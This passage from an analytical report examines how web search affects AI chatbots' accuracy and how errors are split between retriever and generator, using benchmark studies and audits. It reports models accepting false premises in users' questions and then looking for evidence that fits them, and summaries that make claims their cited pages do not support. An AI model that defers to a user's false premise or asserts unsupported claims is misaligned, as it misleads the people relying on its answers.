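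Kale's tables for the other models cannot show which, because they conflict with the overall accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper. GPT-5's table covers 655 searched questions, and the model got 237 of them right without search. Even if it got all 128 questions outside the table right, its closed-book accuracy would be 46.6%, not the reported 75.5%. The tables for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini have the same problem, and only Haiku's table is consistent with its overall accuracy.

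The rates also depend on the questions. When the model's memory is certain to be out of date, *a* is zero, so a search cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### The wrong query or the wrong page

To find out why searches failed, two annotators read samples of wrong answers that the models gave after searching. They looked at the query, the results and the answer, and assigned each failure to the earliest step that could explain it.

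In one case, the model was asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later chief executive. In another, the query about Mozambique's president in 1996 was fine, but the model relied on a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president, who was no longer in office by 1996. In a third, the model found a list of Olympic host cities that included Paris in 2024, but answered that the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo.

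The shares of failures, in percent, were:

| Model and questions | Bad query | Bad sources | Misused evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, older | 51.4 | 33.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, recent | 44.6 | 44.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, older | 57.8 | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recent | 39.4 | 47.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5, older | 49.8 | 39.5 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, older | 59.9 | 23.0 | 17.1 |
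| Claude Sonnet 4.6, recent | 43.7 | 40.1 | 16.2 |

The table omits GPT-5 on recent facts because Kale's shares for it add up to 106.8%. The sample sizes are also doubtful. Kale describes drawing 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, but GPT-5 gave only about 73 wrong answers on those facts. Because the annotators chose the earliest sufficient cause, they counted a bad query followed by a misread page only as a bad query. Still, misused evidence is the smallest category in every row, usually by a wide margin. Bad sources matter more for recent facts, where many pages still give the old answer.

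Kale then tried a much simpler system on the recent facts. A program searched Google for every question and took the titles and snippets of the top two results. The same model summarised them and answered from the summary, with its own search tool off. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% for GPT-5-mini, from 60.8% to 85.3% for Haiku 4.5, from 71.4% to 90.9% for GPT-5 and from 66.2% to 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

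Part of the improvement came from always searching. If GPT-5-mini had searched on the 36 questions where it didn't, and had done as well on them as the simple system did overall, it would have closed more than half the gap. Haiku would have closed about a third. The rest could come from better queries, Google's index or the way the program presented the results, but the experiment does not separate these. The questions also suited the simple system, since Kale had picked ones that the top two results should answer. The system would probably do much worse on questions that take several searches.

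### Same-day news in six languages

News a few hours old is a harder test, because few pages cover it and it is not in the model's memory. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such news every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash turned new articles from six BBC services into 150 multiple-choice questions, 25 each in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The models answered all 2,100 questions with their developers' search tools turned on.

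Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Having five answer options to choose from made the test easier. When the researchers repeated it for one day in April and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%.

Switching off search lowered the models' accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still answered 51% to 61% correctly, well above the 20% expected from guessing, because much of the day's news concerns people and disputes already covered in their training data.

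Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details from the BBC article. Only 3.3% were plain misreadings of the right source, but the judges had separate categories for models that overrode the evidence with their own beliefs (8.2%), attached a fact to the wrong person or place (4.5%), mixed up dates (1.8%) or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" (1.5%). Together with misreading, these make up 19.3% of the errors, not far from Kale's figures for misused evidence. The remaining 9.2% were correct findings in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough.

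Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote and understood Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but one model answered from English sources that put it at 10–12%. The models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions. All queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

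The mariners example also shows a limit of the method. The answer key is whatever the BBC article reported, and another source's figure could be correct for a different year or definition. Some of the 32.7% were therefore true statements that did not answer the question.

Sometimes the error starts with the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues took English questions and changed one detail in each so that the premise was false. In one case, an article described the nine victims of an avalanche, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One of the answer options repeated the description of the victims. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models take the user's account as given and then look for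 evidence that fits it. Flagging a false premise did not always lead to the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but got only 46% of the answers right. The test had only 100 questions per model, all written to mislead, so it does not measure how often ordinary users get such answers.

### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Longer answers give a model more chances to misuse a source. The ones most people see are Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending searches to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 short claims and compare each with the text of the pages the overview cited.

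It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, as Petrova (2026) reported in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. The average overview contained 13 claims, so between one and two were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For instance, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The other 7.0% did not appear in the cited pages.

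Claims in that last group may well be true. One overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS. That made the claim ungrounded, but the researchers did not check whether it was wrong. They also left out videos and posts on social platforms. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram made up almost 13% of the citations, and some of the missing support may have been there. The checking seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts. More than half of the searches were about sport, though, so the average is weak evidence about medicine or law.

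Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on additional searches, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Drawing on several pages cannot be the explanation, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every cited page they could read. Google may have used pages it didn't cite, but then the reader has no way to check the claim.

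Health questions gave worse results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 of them in September and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The gap between the two studies is partly due to their methods. The health study used a different checking program, which agreed with people on 81% of statements and tended to be too strict, so the researchers corrected their estimate for this. Its questions were also long and detailed, averaging 44 words.

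Citing better websites might not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no link between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it. A reader who checks the citations in a health overview therefore won't learn much about whether the advice is good.

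### Confidence after a search

If a model knew when its search had gone badly, it could warn the user or search again. Kale asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer on the older facts from 0 to 1 and calculated the expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so lower is better. Search made it worse for every model, even though their accuracy rose:

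| Model | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident. This is plausible, since a model that has just read a web page can cite it even if the page is wrong. But overconfidence alone cannot produce the reported calibration errors. The most overconfident model possible would give every answer a confidence of 1, and its calibration error would equal its error rate. GPT-5 with search had an error rate of 0.093, well below its reported calibration error of 0.17. Either GPT-5 was also underconfident about some right answers, or Kale calculated the calibration error on a different set of questions. The figures for GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4.6 have the same problem. Together, the figures suggest that a model's stated confidence is less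 reliable after a search, but they don't show that it is simply too high.

### NewsGuard's audits

The best-known claim that search makes chatbots less truthful comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false stories. Each audit asks every chatbot about ten false claims then spreading online, using three prompts per claim, for a total of 30 answers per chatbot. According to Euronews (2025), one prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the safeguards. Analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

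NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The results, in percent, with debunks worked out by subtraction, were:

| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Did not answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |

NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots used to decline such questions and now search a web that propagandists have filled with false stories. The chatbots repeated false claims almost twice as often as before, but they also debunked more of them. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in a press release that the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%.

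The audit can't show how much of this was due to search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that since the earlier audit, developers had given chatbots access to the web and trained them to decline less often. A chatbot that stopped declining would give more false answers even without search. The companies had also released new models, and the two audits tested different false claims. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and its results change as fact-checks appear and companies adjust their systems.

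According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of them a year later. It was built around web search from the start, so gaining web access cannot explain the decline, though changes to its search or to the web itself might.

The results also vary a lot from month to month. In June 2025, NewsGuard found false claims in 28.49% of 330 answers. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the figure at 20%, and in August it was 35%. That 15-point rise in one month is nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the whole year, and web search was not new in August. With only ten claims per audit, one or two unusually hard to debunk can move the average considerably. Isolating the effect of search would require a paired test on the same day, with search on and off.

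Later results look better, but they have the same weakness. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. This test used no malicious prompts, and some of the stories were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond.

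NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. A published correction does not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models before and after it wrote about the claims.

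## Is the retriever or the generator to blame for an error?

Kale's annotators blamed each failed search on the earliest step that could explain it. Other researchers use other rules, so whether a wrong answer counts against the retriever or the generator can depend on the rule. Some researchers give the generator perfect documents and see which errors remain. Others swap one part while holding the other fixed, score each part separately, or trace a failed run step by step. Nearly all have to decide whether the search found enough to answer the question.

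### Did the search find enough?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the retrieved text contains everything needed to give a plausible, definitive answer. If the question is when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a page about the bridge's engineers is relevant, but it is insufficient if it doesn't give the opening date. The answer in the text doesn't have to be right, so a program can apply the definition without an answer key.

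Let S mean that the context is sufficient. A system's error rate then splits in two:

P(error) = P(S) × P(error | S) + P(not S) × P(error | not S),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the search finds sufficient context for 80% of questions. The generator is wrong 5% of the time when it has sufficient context and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The total is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04 + 0.12, or 16%.

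Twelve of those 16 points of error follow a failed search, but the retriever is not solely to blame for them. A generator that declined whenever the context was insufficient would remove all 12 without any change to the retriever.

Partial repairs overlap in the same way. If the retriever found sufficient context for 90% of questions and nothing else changed, the error rate would fall by 5.5 points, to 10.5%. If instead the generator's error rate without sufficient context fell from 60% to 20%, the total would fall by 8 points, to 8%. Both repairs together would bring it to 6.5%, a fall of 9.5 points rather than 13.5, because either repair alone would remove the same 4 points. The error rates don't determine whether the retriever or the generator is to blame for those 4 points.

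Assigning blame requires a standard for each part. A company might require its retriever to find any answer that is in the index, and its generator to decline when the retrieved text doesn't settle the question. If the generator then gives a wrong answer from insufficient text, the generator has failed, and the retriever has failed too if the answer was in the index. A product meant to fall back on the model's memory needs a different standard, because declining also withholds correct answers. In the example, the generator avoids error on 40% of the questions with insufficient context, or 8% of all questions, and some of those may be correct answers.

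Joren and colleagues found that this drawback can be large. They used three sets of questions, two of which require combining several facts, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each context as sufficient or not. On 115 difficult examples, its labels matched human ones 93% of the time. The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the context contained one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest from its training.

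The models also declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o barely changed. Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to withhold answers based on both the sufficiency label and the generator's confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%. The tested models are long out of date, but later work still uses the definition of sufficiency.

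A yes-or-no label is too crude for some questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the retrieved text answers only in part, where the model should answer one part and decline the other. An evaluator may then have to divide the blame for a single reply between the retriever and the generator.

### Perfect documents

A direct test of the generator is to give it the right documents and count the errors that remain. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible for 830 very hard questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are difficult to find online. It provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents to search. Human annotators confirmed which documents held the evidence, about six per question. On average, about three of those were "gold" documents, which contain the final answer.

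GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, and 35.42% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer retriever that matches by meaning. When the researchers gave it all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.49% correctly. Annotators reviewed the remaining 6.51% and confirmed that the documents contained the answers, so the generator is to blame for those errors by almost any standard.

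The retriever isn't responsible for the whole 58-point gap between 35.42% and 93.49%, because GPT-4.1 wrote the queries and decided when to stop searching. With the same retriever, GPT-5 scored 70.12% and averaged about 22 searches per question, compared with nine for GPT-4.1, so a model that searches better could close more than half the gap.

Some of the gap also came from the harness, which showed the model only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a separate category, "packing failure", for answers that never reach the text the generator receives. A two-way split between retriever and generator does not cover such errors.

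Perfect documents also make the generator's job unrealistically easy, since a real search returns some misleading pages. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a harder version of the test, in which the model receives every article it needs mixed with 20 it doesn't. On 50 questions, three models still did better with this mix than with up to 100 results from an ordinary search.

In some fields, retrieving the right document isn't enough to prevent errors. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on questions about unusual medical cases, and models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet made many errors even when given the relevant case report. In more than 40% of these errors, the model did a different task from the one the question set, which a better search engine cannot fix. For example, some answers recommended several interventions instead of the one in the report.

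### Swapping one part at a time

A developer who can change both parts can test every combination. Suppose the accuracies are:

| | Weak generator | Better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak retriever | 40% | 60% |
| Better retriever | 55% | 85% |

If the developer replaces the retriever first, accuracy rises by 15 points, and replacing the generator then adds 30. In the other order, the generator adds 20 points and the retriever 25. The retriever's contribution therefore depends on the order of replacement, because the two changes interact. Together they add 45 points, 10 more than the sum of what each adds alone. A better generator may make more use of the pages that a better retriever finds.

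The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each part's contribution over every possible order. The retriever gets (15 + 25) ÷ 2 = 20 points and the generator gets (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25, which add up to the full 45.

This average gives each order equal weight, so it splits the 10-point bonus evenly even if the developer could only ever replace one part. It also assumes that the parts are separable, although the generator often writes the retriever's queries. The average depends on what the score measures, and plain accuracy penalizes a refusal as much as a falsehood. It divides the credit for the improvement from one particular system to another, and cannot identify which part is at fault in a single wrong answer.

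The gain from improving one part depends heavily on the starting system. On BrowseComp-Plus, moving from GPT-4.1 with BM25 to GPT-5 with the Qwen retriever raises accuracy from 14.58% to 70.12%. The Shapley shares of this gain are 17.5 points for the retriever and 38.0 for the generator. The two parts partly substitute for each other here, since the better retriever adds 20.8 points for GPT-4.1 but only 14.2 for GPT-5, perhaps because GPT-5 makes up for poor results by searching more.

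If the comparison starts from Qwen3-32B, a weaker model that averaged less than one search per question, the better retriever adds only 6.9 points because the model hardly uses it. The retriever's share falls to 10.5 points and the generator's rises to 56.1, although the two retrievers and the final system are the same as before.

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, reached the opposite conclusion about which part matters more. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and tested every combination of three retrievers and two generators on 4,876 passages from a judges' handbook. These are some of their results for correct answers:

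| Retriever | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 73% | 75% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 93% | 95% |

The better retriever adds 20 points and the better generator adds 2, whichever is swapped in first. Because the two don't interact, averaging over both orders to get the Shapley value gives the same numbers. For groundedness, however, the effect of the generator depended on the retriever, so neither generator is simply more grounded. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised groundedness by 10 points with Google's retriever but lowered it by 2 with Kanon 2, a drop that could easily be chance.

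Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval is the main driver of performance in legal systems of this kind. Their choice of components made that result likely, because the two generators were leading models of similar ability, while the retrievers found the right passage 53% and 86% of the time. BrowseComp-Plus compared strong generators with weak ones, and there the generator mattered more. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2. They also used GPT-5.2 to grade answers, including GPT-5.2's own.

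A retriever may also perform poorly because of its settings. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that BM25, the weak retriever in BrowseComp-Plus, can supply good candidate documents if the developer configures it properly and lets the model see enough results.

### Scoring each part separately

Scoring the retriever and the generator separately can show how an error arose, without swapping either one. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) split each answer into claims and compared them with a reference answer and the retrieved passages. They scored the retriever mainly on how many of the reference answer's claims appeared in its passages. They sorted the generator's wrong claims by whether they came from a useful passage (one containing at least one claim from the reference answer), a useless passage or no passage.

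The researchers, most of them at Amazon, tested two retrievers with four generators on 4,162 questions in ten fields. The models are old, but the results for GPT-4 show why separate scores help. Except in the top row, the figures are percentages of all claims in GPT-4's answers.

| | BM25 | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Reference claims that the retriever found | 74.0 | 83.5 |
| Wrong claims, total | 39.0 | 38.0 |
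| Wrong claims from useful passages | 26.2 | 28.9 |
| Wrong claims from useless passages | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wrong claims from no passage | 8.7 | 5.7 |

The better retriever, E5-Mistral, cut invented claims by about a third. But GPT-4 also took more wrong claims from useful passages, so the overall error rate barely changed. A tester who measured only invented claims would have reported a large gain in truthfulness. The answers became somewhat more complete, covering 53.0% of the reference claims instead of 49.7%.

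"Wrong" here means that the reference answer doesn't support the claim. A true detail that GPT-4 added from a good passage therefore counted as an error if the reference answer lacked it, so the error figures for useful passages are probably too high. The scores tracked people's overall preferences between answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators.

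Scoring the retriever and the generator separately still requires a rule for errors that involve both. Butler and Butler check groundedness first. If an answer contains facts that the retrieved passages don't support, they count it as a hallucination by the generator, even if the answer is correct or the retriever missed the right passage. Only a grounded, wrong answer can count as a retrieval error. But they found more hallucinations with the weaker retrievers, so some of the errors they attribute to the generator probably began with a bad search.

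### When the page contradicts the model's memory

These rules differ most when the retrieved text is false. In the earlier Sydney Harbour Bridge example, suppose the search returns only the page with the wrong year, 1923, and the system repeats it.

Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the context is sufficient because it contains a plausible answer, so the error counts as the generator's. RAGChecker would give both parts lower scores, the retriever for missing 1932 and the generator for copying from a useless passage. Butler and Butler would call it a retrieval error, since the answer is grounded and the right passage is missing.

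Now suppose the search also returns a correct page that gives 1932, and the system still answers 1923. Joren and colleagues treat contradictory text as insufficient unless something in it resolves the conflict, so the blame moves from the generator to the retriever. Butler and Butler would move it the other way and call this a reasoning error, because the retriever found the right passage and the generator didn't use it.

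A fairer verdict depends on whether the model had grounds to question the page, which its closed-book answers can show.

Telling a model to be careful may not help when the retrieved passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models received a passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. An instruction to decline worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A false date looks just like a true one, so requiring the generator to catch it assumes that the generator has another source of knowledge. Larger models remember more and might do better.

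### When the model writes the queries

Modern systems often search dozens of times for one question, with the model choosing each query, so a failure to find the evidence can be the model's fault. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using the same retriever and harness for all. It classified a failed run as a retrieval gap if the run never found a gold document, and as a utilization gap if it found one and still failed.

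For five of the six models, retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures. But the share of gold documents that the models found ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. Since all the models used the same retriever, the difference must come from how they searched. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a "retriever error", where a sound query fails to return the evidence, from a "search error", where the query is misdirected.

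Models with similar accuracy can need different repairs. Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68.6%, but most of Kimi's failures were utilization gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps. Many of Kimi's failures were runs that ended without an answer, and excluding them lowers the share of retrieval gaps in Kimi's errors from 48.0% to 24.4%. The lower figure is better for assessing truthfulness, because an unfinished run gives the user no false information.

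The utilization gap may include some errors that the model could hardly have avoided. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that for 13.5% of questions, no gold document had the answer in those tokens. The models could open full documents, but typically did so only one to three times per question.

Two other studies of BrowseComp report different main causes of failure, but they test different systems and classify failures by different rules. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) examines 335 failures by a GPT-5 system and finds that in 58% of them the right answer had turned up repeatedly during the run. It classes these as failures to verify. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures to poor exploration, meaning that the model never settled on a good direction for its search. It labels each run by the earliest stage at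 which the error became unrecoverable. A run that set off in the wrong direction and later passed over the right answer could therefore count as an exploration failure in *Explore Before Committing* and a verification failure in *ArcticSwarm*.

The source of errors also depends on the questions. In *Explore Before Committing*, exploration failures made up only about 6% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) reports that retrieval failures were the main problem on one collection, while on two Wikipedia collections the models usually had the evidence but failed to put it together. A claim that "retrieval is the bottleneck" should therefore specify the test set as well as the system.

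### Tracing a failed run step by step

Some systems divide the work among several agents, with one browsing the web, another reading files and a third coordinating. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 such systems. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. When a failure has several such errors, they blame the earliest.

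This is hard even for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Language models did poorly even with the best method for each task. GPT-4o identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once, and the exact step 14.2% of the time when given the log one step at a time. In a later test on the dataset's longer, hand-built system, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the agent 59.77% of the time but the step only 6.90% of the time. A judge can easily pick the right agent for the wrong reason, especially when there are few to choose from.

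Some of the difficulty comes from missing information. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) estimate that developers could not reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. They recorded 220 new failures in full. An AI judge that had only the agents' outputs found the right step 17% of the time and the right agent 54% of the time. With complete records, it found the right step 30% of the time and the right agent 66% of the time. Letting the judge rerun parts of the task raised the step figure to 33%.

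Chen, Wang and colleagues also changed the rule for blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still be saved until the check failed. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the agent that invented the fact is to blame, because correcting that earlier mistake would also have saved the run. Given the same evidence, the verdict depends on whether the system assigned an agent to check facts.

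In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use no human labels. They built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an AI agent reliably failed. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. From the success rate with the replacement, it then subtracts the success rate when the agent's original action is replayed at the same point. Without this control, replaying a random step would seem to repair 27.7% of failures, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try.

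Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis also scored the models on how often they picked the same step as the others. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on actual repairs, so a model's agreement with others about where a run went wrong is a poor guide to how well it can fix the error.

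High scores on some older tests may mean even less, because a rule that always blames the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets, according to research cited by Canale and Soulis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives one reason. When an agent fails by leaving something out, there is no harmful action to label, so the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

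A successful repair during replay doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause, because a late action can repair an early mistake. Several steps may also interact, just as a retriever and a generator do. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them, but the evidence that its method finds the right steps comes from synthetic cases. Replay also requires an environment that the tester can restore exactly, which is possible in a simulated shop but not on the live web.

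### Products that hide what they retrieved

Outsiders who test a commercial product often see only the answer and its citations. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. The study could trace some errors to the retrieved evidence, but it gives only overall results for OpenAI's service because that service had no comparable public record of what it retrieved.

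The overall error rate is not enough to tell whether the retriever or the generator is to blame. The 16% in the earlier example came from a search that succeeded 80% of the time, with three-quarters of the errors following a failed search. A search that succeeded 95% of the time would give the same total if the generator were wrong 14% of the time with sufficient context and 54% without it (13.3 + 2.7 = 16). In that system, five-sixths of the errors would occur when the generator has sufficient context. Users would notice no difference between the two systems, but developers would mainly need to improve the retriever in the first and the generator in the second.

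Outsiders can still run partial tests. They can read the cited pages, as Xu and colleagues did with Google's AI Overviews, although the generator may have used other pages or only fragments of the cited ones. They can also paste in the right document and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, the generator is at least partly at fault. If the answer is now right, the generator can use good evidence, but the tester still can't tell whether the model wrote a bad query, the retriever missed the page or the harness cut out the crucial sentence.

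## Can honest parts make a dishonest system?

A company spokesperson can tell the public something that she believes but her colleagues know is false. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Truthful AI* that we might then say the company has lied even though she hasn't. They expected future AI systems to have many entangled parts, so that a system could output a falsehood even though no identifiable part had said anything it didn't believe. A search product already has some of that structure, with its index, harness, generator and filters.

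Evans and colleagues add a third property to truthfulness and honesty. They call a speaker undeluded if everything it believes is true. A speaker that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful, because it states only what it believes, and everything it believes is true. This argument assumes a single speaker, but in a product with several models, one may have the right answer while another writes the reply.

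### What honesty can mean for each part

A search index has no beliefs and asserts nothing, so it can't be honest or dishonest. It can be faithful if it returns pages as their authors published them, with their addresses and dates, and ranks them by how well they answer the question. A faithful harness marks where it cut a passage, and a faithful citation links to the page the generator used. If a company secretly sells places in the ranking, the company is being dishonest, not the index.

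Of the system's parts, only the models resemble speakers. Philosophers dispute whether a model believes anything, but testers can work with the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. An honest generator doesn't contradict those answers, and an honest checker (a model that reviews the generator's draft) reports the verdict it reached.

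The people involved can be honest or dishonest in the ordinary sense. They include whoever wrote the web pages, the model's developer and the operator, which is the business that builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt.

### A faithful copy of a false page

In the earlier example, the search returns only a page that wrongly gives 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The index returns the page unaltered, the harness passes on the whole page, and the generator, which has no reliable memory of the date, repeats the wrong year. Every part is faithful or honest, and the system as a whole has made an honest mistake.

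Evans and colleagues would not necessarily penalise it. Their proposed standard covers "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Nobody was negligent if the falsehood came from an outside source that the system had good reason to trust. If it had no such reason, the developer or whoever instructed the system is responsible. The bridge answer would probably count as negligent if comparable models know the date from memory, because the system could then have noticed the conflict.

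The sentence would be true if it attributed the date to the linked page, but it could still mislead readers who don't notice that it is about the page and not about the bridge.

### True sentences that mislead together

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a sleep supplement, and two found a benefit while eight found none. The retriever ranks the two positive reports first because their wording most closely matches the user's question, and the harness has room to pass only those two to the generator. The generator describes both accurately, so every sentence in its answer is true and grounded, yet the user concludes that the supplement works. A person who had read all ten reports and mentioned only those two would be deceiving the user. Here nobody intended to deceive, and the generator never received the other eight reports.

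Caveats can disappear in a similar way. Suppose five models summarise a finding in turn, each working from the previous model's summary, and each keeps the words "in mice" 90% of the time. The caveat survives all five summaries only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), although each model is fairly reliable on its own.

Words can also change meaning between sources. A forum post, *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, notes that speakers can mislead by switching between definitions of a word. An answer assembled from several sources can do this by accident. If one page counts everyone who has registered for an app as a user and a later page counts only people who open it weekly, quoting both figures side by side will falsely suggest that the number of users collapsed.

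Tests that check one claim at a time miss all of this except the lost caveat. Evans and colleagues' standard also misses much of it, by design. They distinguish "broad" truthfulness, which also rules out misleading people with true statements, from "narrow" truthfulness, which only requires avoiding falsehoods. They chose the narrow kind because it is easier to define and enforce, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information.

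Their remedy for misleading truths, which they call truthfulness amplification, is to let users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds. This works well if the system knows what it left out. But the generator in the supplement example has read two positive trials and no negative ones, so it could honestly answer that further research would probably not change the user's mind.

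### Ten claims at 90%

Uncertainty causes trouble even when every part reports it correctly. Suppose a report contains ten claims, and the model holds each with 90% confidence and is right about 90% of such claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

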